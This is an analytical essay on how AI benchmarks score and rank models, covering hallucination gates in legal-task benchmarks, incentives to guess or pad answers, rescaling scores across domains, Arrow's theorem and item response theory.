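That argument is convincing for a memo that goes straight to a client, but less so for a draft. The same article describes a benchmark that mirrors how partners review associates' work, and a partner can add a ninth risk to a draft much faster than they can write the whole memo. A false statement is harder to repair than an omission if nothing in the text marks it as doubtful. That is a reason to penalise hallucinations more heavily than missing points, and all-pass grading alone does not do this.

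*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models answer requests using a supplied document. A response passes only if the document supports all of its factual claims. With that rule alone, a model could do well by saying very little. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the document discusses the company's revenue, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The graders therefore first decide whether the response properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it is ineligible and counts as a failure, however accurate it is.

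### The gate in Harvey's legal benchmark

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Harvey's benchmark on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives the results from July, when the test had all-pass grading but no gate. Claude Fable 5 came first with 14.2%, although it passed 93.6% of individual criteria, and 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. Low scores on this benchmark therefore result mostly from all-pass grading, and a gate can only lower them further.

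The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, adds a rule that a task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor hallucinations, which are real errors unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, don't change the score. Artificial Analysis added the rule after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affect which of two documents lawyers prefer. Three language models now judge every criterion, and a task's score is otherwise the share of the three that found every criterion passed.

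According to Artificial Analysis, a separate check finds hallucinations in two steps. One judge lists statements that may be false and quotes the evidence. Another compares each item with the same documents, upholds or dismisses it, and decides how serious it is. The check covers three kinds of error: contradicting a document, attributing something to a document that doesn't contain it, and making a specific claim about the case that has no basis in any of the files. The gate therefore applies to unsupported claims as well as false ones.

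The December 2026 results include these models:

| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed more criteria than any other model in the top 15 but came tenth. Astra for Law, which came first, is set up for law, while the others are general models. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the original release as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work.

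### Scores with and without the gate

The gate may not account for the whole 12-point gap between Astra for Law and Muse Spark 1.3, because the two models might also differ in how often they pass every criterion. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish all-pass rates without the gate, so readers have to estimate them.

Astra for Law averages 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so at most about 3% of its tasks can contain one. Removing the gate could therefore raise its score by at most about three points, to roughly 24%.

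The best evidence for other models comes from a second testing firm, Vals AI. Its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives ungated all-pass rates on Harvey's 120 held-out tasks. Nine of the models it covers are also in Artificial Analysis's top 15. The table uses each model's maximum or highest listed effort setting at Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Without gate (Vals AI) | With gate (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task |
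|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The four models at the top of the table hallucinate often, and the gate cuts their scores by about half. The two GPT-6.2 models rarely hallucinate, and the gate lowers their scores by only about 8%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks fifth of the nine models without the gate and first with it.

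Vals AI warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. The last three rows show why, because those models did better on the gated test even though a gate can't raise a score. The firms use different judges and give the models different tools, which evidently can change scores by a couple of points or more. Claude Fable 5.2 is the hardest to explain, since it hallucinated often and still scored higher with the gate. But judges and tools alone seem unlikely to halve the scores of four models that hallucinate often and barely change those of two that don't.

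Vals AI's results do not include Muse Spark 1.3. The five models there with the highest criterion pass rates, between 95.5% and 96.3%, had all-pass rates between 21% and 27%. If Muse Spark 1.3's all-pass rate would also be in that range, the gate removed more than half of its score, and without the gate it would be roughly level with Astra for Law.

### Gates and length

Long answers are more likely than short ones to fail a gate. If each claim has a 1% chance of being seriously false and errors are independent, an answer with 100 claims has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no seriously false claims. The table also shows the chances at 0.2%, the rate Harvey reported for its assistant in 2024.

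| Claims in the answer | Chance of no false claim at 1% | Chance of no false claim at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 55% |

If 1% of a model's claims are false and a memo passes only when all its claims are true, the model would pass about nine out of ten memos of 10 claims each, but would usually fail a single memo containing all 100 claims. It would make one false claim on average in either case. A score based on the proportion of false claims would be the same on average for both, which is the main advantage of proportional scoring when answers differ in length.

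Errors in real documents are probably not independent. If a model misreads the date of a contract, it may also get the notice period, the deadline and the amount of a late fee wrong. Suppose 1% of claims are false and the false claims come in groups of five. A 100-claim answer then contains 0.2 groups on average, and its chance of containing no false claims is about 82%, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Two models with the same share of false claims can therefore get very different scores from a gate.

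Muse Spark 1.3's results suggest that its hallucinations are concentrated in certain tasks, perhaps the ones in which it also missed criteria. It averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. If these were scattered at random, only about 19% of its tasks would contain none. To score 8.9%, it would then have to pass every criterion on nearly half of those tasks, but no model in Vals AI's results passed every criterion on more than 27% of all tasks.

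The heavy penalty on long answers is easier to defend when every model has the same task. Harvey's tasks have between 44 and 90 criteria, so a model can't pass with a short memo, and the gate mainly discourages material that nobody requested. But when tasks vary, a model with a constant error rate will score lower in a domain that needs long reports than in one that needs short letters, even if it knows both subjects equally well.

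### Padding with trivial truths

Proportional scores have the opposite problem, because a model can dilute its errors. The long answer in the earlier example has 30 true claims and 10 false ones. If the model adds 60 trivial true claims, such as that the takeover has a buyer and a seller, the answer's precision rises from .75 to .90, its F1@20 from .86 to .95, and its points, with a penalty of 3, from 0 to 60. The answer still contains the ten false claims, which are now harder to find.

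Discarding irrelevant claims helps only a little, because an obvious statement can still be relevant. Evaluators can instead award points for a fixed list of requirements and deduct points for errors, as Harvey did. They can also cap the credit for true claims. If the cap is 20 points and each false claim still loses 3, the long answer scores −10 with or without the padding, and the short answer scores 6.

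Padding an answer does not raise its score under a gate, because each added claim is another chance to fail. But after one serious error, further errors do not lower the score, so a developer who reduces the number from ten to two sees no improvement. Artificial Analysis partly makes up for this by publishing the number of hallucinations per task beside the score.

### Doubtful claims under a gate

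Combined with all-pass grading, a gate can make models less cautious about claims that they can't confirm. Suppose a model has met 54 of 55 criteria and is 70% sure of the fact needed for the last one. It scores zero if it leaves the fact out or gets it wrong, but stating the fact gives it a 70% chance of full marks. It should therefore guess, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues proved this result for right-or-wrong grading, and it holds here because the final mark is again either full credit or nothing.

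The model's best choice changes if the evaluator keeps the gate but gives partial credit for criteria. The table assumes a wrong statement would be a material hallucination. The last column shows the confidence above which stating the fact raises the model's expected score.

| Rule | Expected score if it leaves the fact out | Expected score if it states the fact | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
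| All-pass with a gate | 0 | .70 | Above 0% |
| Share of criteria, minus 3 criteria per false claim | .982 | .978 | 75% |
| Share of criteria with a gate | .982 | .70 | 98% |
| One missed criterion allowed, with a gate | 1 | .70 | 100% |

Artificial Analysis reports the measure in the last row, which it calls a near-pass rate, alongside its main score. It also reports a version that allows two missed criteria. Unlike the main score, both measures reward a model for leaving out a point it can't confirm, so they deserve more attention than they get in a secondary chart.

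Some other benchmarks already give partial credit but score certain failures as zero. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out office tasks in simulated business software. Artificial Analysis scores a model by the percentage of objectives it completes, but gives it zero if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, gives zero to a change that fails any check its designers marked as blocking, and a weighted score to other changes. Both rules penalise damage more than unfinished work. For legal memos, the same rule would set the confidence threshold at 98%. That may be too strict for a draft that a lawyer will review, so deducting the value of a few criteria for each false claim would be a reasonable compromise.

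### Deciding which errors are material

If any error failed a document, almost all long documents would fail, so evaluators have to decide which errors are serious. In a memo about buying a software company, telling the buyer it doesn't need a supplier's consent when the contract requires it is a serious error, while misspelling a job title is a minor one. The seriousness of other errors depends on where they appear. If the memo gives the company's price as $485 million instead of $458 million in a background paragraph, a reader might take this for a typing error, but the same mistake in a calculation of the buyer's potential losses could change the advice.

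Whether the checker classes an error as minor or material can affect the ranking. Each of Harvey's 120 tasks is worth 0.83 percentage points. If the checker reclassified one minor error as material in each of three otherwise perfect memos, GPT-6.2 Astra's score would fall from 15.0% to 12.5%, and it would drop from second place to fifth. A proportional score would hardly change, because each reclassified error is only one of hundreds of claims. But proportional scores also depend on a judgement about severity. Counting every false claim equally assumes that a wrong job title matters as much as a missing consent, which is less plausible than most attempts to distinguish between them.

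Artificial Analysis excludes citations of case law, statutes and legal doctrine from its hallucination check, because the checker compares the work only with the documents supplied for the task. A memo that cites an invented court case can therefore pass the check. Stanford HAI notes that the US Chief Justice, John Roberts, warned lawyers about hallucinations in his 2023 annual report. Astra for Law's 0.03 material hallucinations per task is a good result for fidelity to the client's documents, but it doesn't cover the law that its work relies on.

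## Rescaling scores so that domains can be averaged

A benchmark that covers several domains gives each model a score in each domain, and most leaderboards average these scores to rank the models. Suppose Model X scores 40 in law and 60 in medicine, while Model Y scores 50 and 48. X averages 50 and Y averages 49, so X ranks first. This ranking depends on each domain's weight (how much it counts in the average) and scale (the units of its scores). An evaluator can put Y first by changing either one, without retesting the models.

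### Weighting and scaling

Evaluators can weight scores by question or by domain. If a test has 100 law questions and 300 medicine questions and the evaluator pools them, medicine counts for three quarters of the total, and X leads Y by 55 to 48.5. If the question counts are reversed, Y leads X by 49.5 to 45. Averaging the two domain scores instead gives each domain half the weight, however many questions it has.

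Weighting every question equally gives more weight to domains with more questions. Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research work done in a computer terminal, has 19 tasks in the life sciences and 8 in the earth sciences. Artificial Analysis averages over tasks, so the life sciences count more than twice as much as the earth sciences. In its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, Artificial Analysis sets the weights directly and gives AA-Omniscience and Terminal-Bench-Science 15% each. Weighting the index's 5,156 questions and tasks equally would give them 58% and about 1%. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard for Arabic-language tests, uses at most 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each subset, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

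The main argument for rescaling is that even equal weights don't give domains equal influence. If all models score between 60 and 64 in law and between 20 and 80 in medicine, differences in law can change the average of the two by at most 2 points, while differences in medicine can change it by up to 30. Medicine therefore determines nearly the whole ranking.

The argument for rescaling is strongest when scores come in different units. Averaging a chess-style rating of 1,400 with an accuracy of 0.6 would be meaningless. The argument is weaker when domains share a unit, for example if law and medicine scores are both percentages of questions. If models' scores have a spread of 4 points in law and 60 in medicine, the choice of model may simply matter less in law, and the plain average reflects that. Stretching the law scores to match the spread in medicine would make a 1-point difference in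 law count as much as a 15-point difference in medicine.

Most methods of rescaling subtract one number from a domain's scores and divide by another:

rescaled average = sum over domains of weight × (score − *c*) / *r*

Within a domain, *c* and *r* are the same for every model. Subtracting *c* therefore lowers every model's average by the same amount and can't change the ranking. Dividing by *r* can change it, because it has the same effect as dividing the domain's weight by *r*.

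The table lists the usual methods. In the formulas, *s* is a model's score in a domain, *a* is its accuracy and *k* is the number of options in a multiple-choice question.

| Method | Formula | Score of zero means | Depends on the other models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance correction | (*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*) | Same as random guessing | No |
| Fixed range | (*s* − low) / (high − low) | At the chosen lower limit | No |
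| Expert baseline | *s* / expert's score | Same as before rescaling | No |
| Min-max | (*s* − worst) / (best − worst) | Worst model tested | Yes |
| z-score | (*s* − mean) / standard deviation | Average of the models tested | Yes |
| Win rate | Share of other models beaten | Beats no other model | Yes |

### Chance correction on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Someone who guesses at random gets 50% on a test with two options per question and 10% on one with ten. Chance correction rescales both scores to zero and leaves a perfect score at 100%. The first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of freely available models, averaged raw scores. The company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why it adopted chance correction for the second version.

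GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, has ten, so a raw score of 30% becomes 6.7 on GPQA and 22.2 on MMLU-Pro. By raw average, the tests that looked hardest were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro. After the correction, GPQA, where most models had been scoring close to chance, replaced MMLU-Pro in the hardest two.

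Hugging Face points out that the correction amounts to changing each test's weight. It multiplies differences between models by *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of answer options. This factor is 2 for two options, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten. On GPQA, which has four options, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 before its training as a chatbot and 4.92 afterwards, a drop of nearly 15 points. The raw scores, before the correction, are about 39.8% and 28.7%, a drop of 11 points.

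The parts of a test may also differ in how many answer options they offer. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the example of MuSR, a reasoning test with three parts. A model scores 70% on murder mysteries, which have two options per question, 40% on object placement, which has five, and 60% on team allocation, which has three. Correcting each part separately gives 40, 25 and 40, for an average of 35.

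The leaderboard also raised any corrected score below zero to zero, which can matter more than the correction itself. Hugging Face illustrates the new method with two models, A and B, on a free-response test and a two-option test. The corrected averages below follow from its formula:

| | Free response | Two options | Raw average | Corrected, with floor | Corrected, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
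| A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 5 | −5 |

The last column shows that B's lead comes from the floor, although Hugging Face attributes it to the correction. Without a floor, the correction doubles A's advantage on the two-option test and widens A's overall lead.

The floor is reasonable if B's 40% was bad luck, as Hugging Face assumes. That is plausible on 100 questions but almost impossible on 1,000. The floor also favours guessers slightly, because good luck raises their score but bad luck can't take it below zero. A model that guesses on 100 two-option questions would average about 4 points instead of 0.

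Chance correction assumes that a model without the answer picks at random. A model that can rule out some options does better than chance, and one that favours a plausible wrong option does worse. The correction adjusts only for question format, not difficulty. On open questions, where random guessing scores practically nothing, the formula leaves scores unchanged. It therefore can't help compare law with medicine in AA-Omniscience, where both domains use open questions.

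### Fixed ranges and expert baselines

Artificial Analysis uses a fixed range for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that contributes 15 of the 100 points in the Intelligence Index. Its results are Elo ratings, which turn head-to-head comparisons into a number, as in chess. The conversion is

clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where "clamp" sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1,000 by definition, which converts to 0.25. An extra 100 Elo points add 0.05, or 0.75 points of the index.

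A model's rating depends on the models it has been compared with, but Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses for each model when that model is added, so later models can't change an earlier model's contribution. The limits of 500 and 2,500 are a judgement about which differences matter. If the upper limit were 2,000, the same 100 Elo points would add one full point to the index, and only one or two points have separated the leading models. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change the limits as models improve, which would keep the test useful but make old and new index scores hard to compare.

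Dividing by an expert's score gives a more meaningful unit. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions of GPQA, people with PhDs answer 65% correctly and skilled non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis. A model that scores 45% would reach 69% of the expert level. But random guessing scores 25%, and if the evaluator first corrects both scores for chance, the model reaches only 50% of the expert level. The method also assumes that the experts in each domain are equally good and took the test under the same rules as the models. It works poorly for net scores. If cautious experts have a net score of 50 in law and careless ones have 5 in medicine, a model with 10 in both gets 0.2 in law and 2 in medicine. If the experts' net score is negative, worse models get higher ratios.

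### The link with the correction for guessing

Chance correction gives the same result as the correction for guessing in school tests, provided that the model answers every question. The school formula deducts 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. With no blanks, the share of wrong answers is 1 − *a*, so the score as a share of all questions is

*a* − (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) = (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1) = (*a* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*)

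The last step divides the numerator and denominator by *k*. The same formula therefore puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale and removes the average gain from blind guessing.

The identity extends to any penalty. For a model that answers everything, a net score with confidence threshold *t* equals

(*a* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Chance correction is the case where *t* is 1/*k*. At a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50% and the formula becomes 2*a* − 1.

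The two corrections differ when a model abstains, because accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. If a model gets 50 of 100 four-option questions right, gets 10 wrong and skips 40, guessing at random on the skipped questions would add 10 correct answers on average.

| | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Chance correction | Correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips 40 questions | 50 | 10 | 40 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
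| Guesses on them | 60 | 40 | 0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

Guessing gains nothing on average under the school formula but gains 13 points under chance correction, so a leaderboard that corrects accuracy for chance still rewards guessing, as plain accuracy does.

Evaluators also shouldn't apply chance correction to a net score that already has a larger penalty. With four options and a penalty of 1, a random guesser scores −50. Rescaling so that −50 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100 would raise the score of a model that never answers from 0 to 33.

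### Scales set by the other models

Min-max, z-scores and win rates base the scale on the tested models, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose limits or test experts. But this also means that adding a third model can change the order of X and Y. The table shows examples, with the added model's law and medicine scores in brackets. Each cell gives X's average and then Y's.

| Model added | Plain average | Min-max | z-score | Win rate |
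|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 49 | .50, .50 | .00, .00 | .50, .50 |
| Z (30, 20) | 50, 49 | .75, .85 | .52, .77 | .75, .75 |
| W (0, 40) | 50, 49 | .90, .70 | .88, .38 | .75, .75 |
| V (49, 47) | 50, 49 | .50, .54 | .00, .10 | .50, .75 |

Under min-max scaling, Y ranks above X when Z is in the pool, and X ranks above Y when W replaces Z, although Z and W are worse than both X and Y in both domains. With Z in the pool, law scores run from 30 to 50 and medicine scores from 20 to 60. Y's 10-point lead in law becomes 10/20, or .50, and X's 12-point lead in medicine becomes 12/40, or .30. With W instead, the range is 50 points in law and 20 in medicine, so a point in medicine now counts for more than a point in law, and the same leads become .20 and .60.

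Min-max assumes that the best and worst models tested represent the same two levels of ability in every domain. That is hard to believe when the worst model may be tiny or may have failed for technical reasons. Z-scores use the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, so a single extreme model affects the scale less in a large pool. But every model has some influence, and in this small example z-scores give the same reversals as min-max.

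Win rates ignore the size of the gaps. If there are *N* models and no ties, the gap between two models' win rates in a domain is

(1 + number of models between them) / (*N* − 1)

Z and W don't break the tie between X and Y because neither falls between them in either domain. V, a slightly weaker copy of Y, puts Y ahead because it falls between X and Y in law but not in medicine. A slightly weaker copy of X, scoring 39 and 59, would put X ahead instead. Such near-copies are common on leaderboards that list one model at several effort settings, as Artificial Analysis does with Claude Fable 5.2. A developer could also submit them on purpose.

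### HELM's move to mean scores

HELM is a set of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* states that the underlying software entered maintenance mode in June 2026. The earlier leaderboards HELM Classic and HELM Lite ranked models by mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model outscores. CRFM switched to the mean score when it launched HELM Capabilities in March 2025, because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change a lot when scores change slightly. If ten of 21 models score between 60 and 61 in a domain, a model that improves from 59.9 to 61.1 passes all ten, and its win rate there rises by 50 percentage points.

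Four of the five tests in HELM Capabilities give scores between 0 and 1. The fifth, WildBench, gives scores from 1 to 10, which Stanford CRFM rescales so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. Because this range is fixed, adding a model can't change the order of two others.

The mean score doesn't correct for unequal spread, so tests on which models differ widely have more influence. HELM Capabilities also doesn't correct for chance. A model that guessed at random would get 25% on GPQA and 10% on MMLU-Pro, which would add 0.07 to its mean over five tests. The top two models at launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were only 0.005 apart, so a modest change to the tests' weights could have reversed their order. The switch still seems right, because readers can check and dispute fixed weights much more easily than weights that change whenever someone adds a model.

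### Arrow's theorem and benchmark rankings

The same difficulty arises in elections, where a candidate with no chance of winning can affect who wins. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual rankings into one. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to benchmarks by treating each metric as a voter that ranks the models. Evaluators can treat domains as voters too.

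The central result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least two voters and three candidates, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If every voter ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.

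The last condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Win rates violate it, as V showed.

Gordienko and colleagues found real cases in HELM's results for MMLU where adding a model reversed the order of two others. For high school world history, one of MMLU's 57 subjects, they took the 15 most accurate models and averaged each one's rank on accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two it lowered only Claude 3 Opus's speed rank. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

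An obvious alternative is to compare models two at a time and let the majority of metrics decide. This can go round in a circle, as in the results for formal logic:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so no model comes first. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles and found at least one in 51 subjects.

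These counts probably overstate the danger for averages across domains. A fast model is often less accurate, while a model that is good at law is usually good at medicine too, so rankings should conflict less often between domains than between accuracy and speed. The results also show only whether a subject contains any such case, not how often a given pair of models would change places. But the best model does sometimes differ between domains, and a 2024 paper by Zhang and Hardt, which Gordienko and colleagues discuss, used Arrow's theorem to show a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking.

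Arrow's theorem also doesn't rule out every ranking. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority comparisons work if the voters' rankings have enough structure. One sufficient pattern is that the models fit on a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, and each metric favours one point and ranks models lower the further they are from it. This pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested. An evaluator could check for it before relying on majority comparisons.

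The plain average avoids the theorem in another way, by using the sizes of the gaps as well as the order. X ranks above Y because X's 12-point lead in medicine is larger than Y's 10-point lead in law, and adding a third model cannot change that. However, this requires treating a point in law as worth the same as a point in medicine. Min-max and z-scores also use the gaps, but the value they give a point depends on the scores of all the models in the pool, so adding or removing one model can change how two others rank.

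### What happens to the zero of a net score

The zero of a net score is meaningful because a model that never answers would get it, but methods that take their scale from the tested models erase this information. Here are three models' net scores at a penalty of 1, before and after min-max:

| | Law | Medicine | Law, min-max | Medicine, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | −10 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
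| Model Q | −25 | 25 | .5 | .5 |
| Model R | −40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All three models did worse in law, and better in medicine, than a model that answers no questions. Yet their rescaled scores are the same in both domains, as their z-scores and win rates would be. P gets the maximum score of 1 in law, although most of its answers there were wrong.

Evaluators can avoid this without changing the ranking if they divide by the range and skip the subtraction, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the averages. The range here is 30 in both domains, so P gets −0.33 in law and 1.33 in medicine. The scores keep their sign, though their units still depend on the pool.

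A fixed range also avoids the dependence. Adding 100 to a net score and halving the result puts every score between 0 and 100. A model that abstains on every question gets 50 in every domain, because each abstention earns half credit. P gets 45 in law and 70 in medicine.

Keeping the score for not answering at zero also helps when domains have different penalties. Suppose an evaluator sets a penalty of 9 for wrong answers in medicine and 1 in history. Changing a wrong answer to a correct one then adds ten points in medicine and two in history, so medicine will tend to dominate a plain average. The evaluator may intend this, since medical errors do more harm. If they only want models to be more careful in medicine, they can divide each domain's score by one plus its penalty. A correct answer is then worth one point more than a wrong one in both domains, not answering still scores zero, and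 the confidence thresholds stay at 90% and 50%.

### AA-Omniscience by domain

AA-Omniscience illustrates the problem. Its chart of net scores by domain colours the best model in each domain green and the worst red, using a separate scale for each domain based on all the models tested. In Jackson and colleagues' November 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

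No model scored above 4.8 overall. The overall score pools the questions from every domain, so a model that did much better than its overall score in one domain must have done worse in another. Some green cells may therefore represent scores near or below zero. The colours are even more misleading for mid-range scores. If scores in a domain ran from −55 to 5, a model halfway between would score −25, but its colour would suggest average rather than harmful performance.

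The chart still orders models correctly within each domain. It can show, for example, that Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but only sixteenth overall. Readers would be misled if they compared colours between domains or took green to mean reliable.

In December 2026 Artificial Analysis still colours its domain chart in this way, and it scales a similar chart of programming languages separately for each language. Claude Fable 5.2 now has an overall net score of 67, so the best score in most domains is surely well above zero. But the worst models' scores still affect what each colour means. If law scores ran from −60 to 70 and health scores from −20 to 70, the colour halfway between red and green would stand for 5 in law and 25 in health. Artificial Analysis could fix this by using one scale for all domains and changing colour at zero. The chart would still show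 the leaders, and also where a model gives more wrong answers than correct ones.

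## Estimating question difficulty, or leaving domains uncombined

Rescaling adjusts a whole domain at once, even though one law question may be trivial and another nearly impossible. Some researchers instead estimate each question's difficulty from many models' answers and account for it when scoring a model. Evaluators can also publish a separate score for each domain rather than combine the scores.

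### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory is a family of statistical methods from educational testing, where students often sit different versions of an exam. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A third number, the question's discrimination, describes how sharply that chance rises with ability. The two-parameter formula describes each question by its difficulty *b* and its discrimination *a*. For a test-taker with ability *θ*,

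P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The table shows the chances for a model with an ability of 1.

| Discrimination | Question of difficulty 0 | Question of difficulty 1 | Question of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing. With a minimum of 25%, the 27% in the table becomes 45%.

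A computer program estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty and discrimination by searching for the values that best explain the observed right and wrong answers. It can then estimate a new model's ability from its answers to any subset of those questions. Suppose one model gets 73% on questions of difficulty 0, and another gets 50% on questions of difficulty 2, all with a discrimination of 1. Their abilities are 1 and 2, so the second model is stronger despite its lower score.

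### When every model answers the same questions

Estimating difficulty has less effect on most leaderboards, because every model answers the same questions. Under the Rasch model, a model's estimated ability then depends only on how many questions it gets right, so the ranking is the same as by accuracy. Under the two-parameter formula, it depends on the total discrimination of the questions the model gets right, so a hard question counts for more only if it also discriminates better. For example, if three questions have discriminations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, a model that gets only the third right will rank above one that gets only the first two right, whatever the difficulty of the questions.

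*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Two models each got 83.3% of the questions right, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The first model did better on the harder questions, which were also better at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones.

Ability estimates can also be more consistent than accuracy. Li and colleagues ranked models on college chemistry questions and again on high school chemistry questions. The two rankings correlated at .44 when based on accuracy and at .90 when based on estimated ability. This is good evidence that weighting questions by discrimination removes some noise within a subject.

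The weights are harder to defend when a test covers several domains. A question has high discrimination if models that do well on the rest of the test also tend to get it right. If models' knowledge of law is mostly unrelated to their knowledge of other subjects, law questions will get low discrimination and count for little, however much they matter to lawyers. Fitting one ability to all the domains therefore weights each domain by how well its scores correlate with the others. This is no better than weighting the domains equally, unless that correlation is what the evaluator cares about. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tried a single ability for six benchmarks and got worse results than with a separate ability for each.

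### Shorter tests for language models

Researchers have used item response theory with language models mainly to save money. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) showed that a model's answers to 100 carefully chosen questions could predict its full score to within about two percentage points on average. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the later metabench project used the records of more than 5,000 models to choose informative questions from six benchmarks.

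Adaptive tests choose different questions for each model. A question is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. At a discrimination of 1, the information from a question is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when the question's difficulty matches the model's ability, but 0.045 when the difficulty is three units above it. The test therefore moves to harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes.

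Hofmann and colleagues estimated the questions' parameters from 102 models, then tested six others at various stages of training. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same skill. With 100 questions per benchmark, the average error was 8.7 places for the adaptive test and 16.9 for accuracy on randomly chosen questions.

Li and colleagues compared several short tests by how closely they reproduced a model's accuracy on the full benchmark. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets. The fixed subsets come from tinyBenchmarks.

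| Benchmark | Random questions | Fixed subset | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2.4 (100) | 1.9 (97) | 2.0 (41) |
| TruthfulQA | 2.1 (100) | 2.5 (97) | 2.3 (48) |
| WinoGrande | 4.9 (100) | 5.0 (100) | 4.8 (70) |

The adaptive test used fewer than 1% of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions, but most of that saving comes from sampling rather than from choosing questions adaptively. It used 30% to 59% fewer questions than a random sample of 100, with about the same error. Fixed subsets can also have large errors. One of metabench's, with 58 HellaSwag questions, was off by 11.5 points on average.

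An adaptive test needs questions whose difficulty is already known, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a new benchmark may not have them. The estimates also become less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues estimated difficulty from models released before May 2024 and tested later models on ARC, a set of science questions, the error was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 when they split the models at random. They also warn that a short test may concentrate on a narrow set of skills unless its designers balance the topics.
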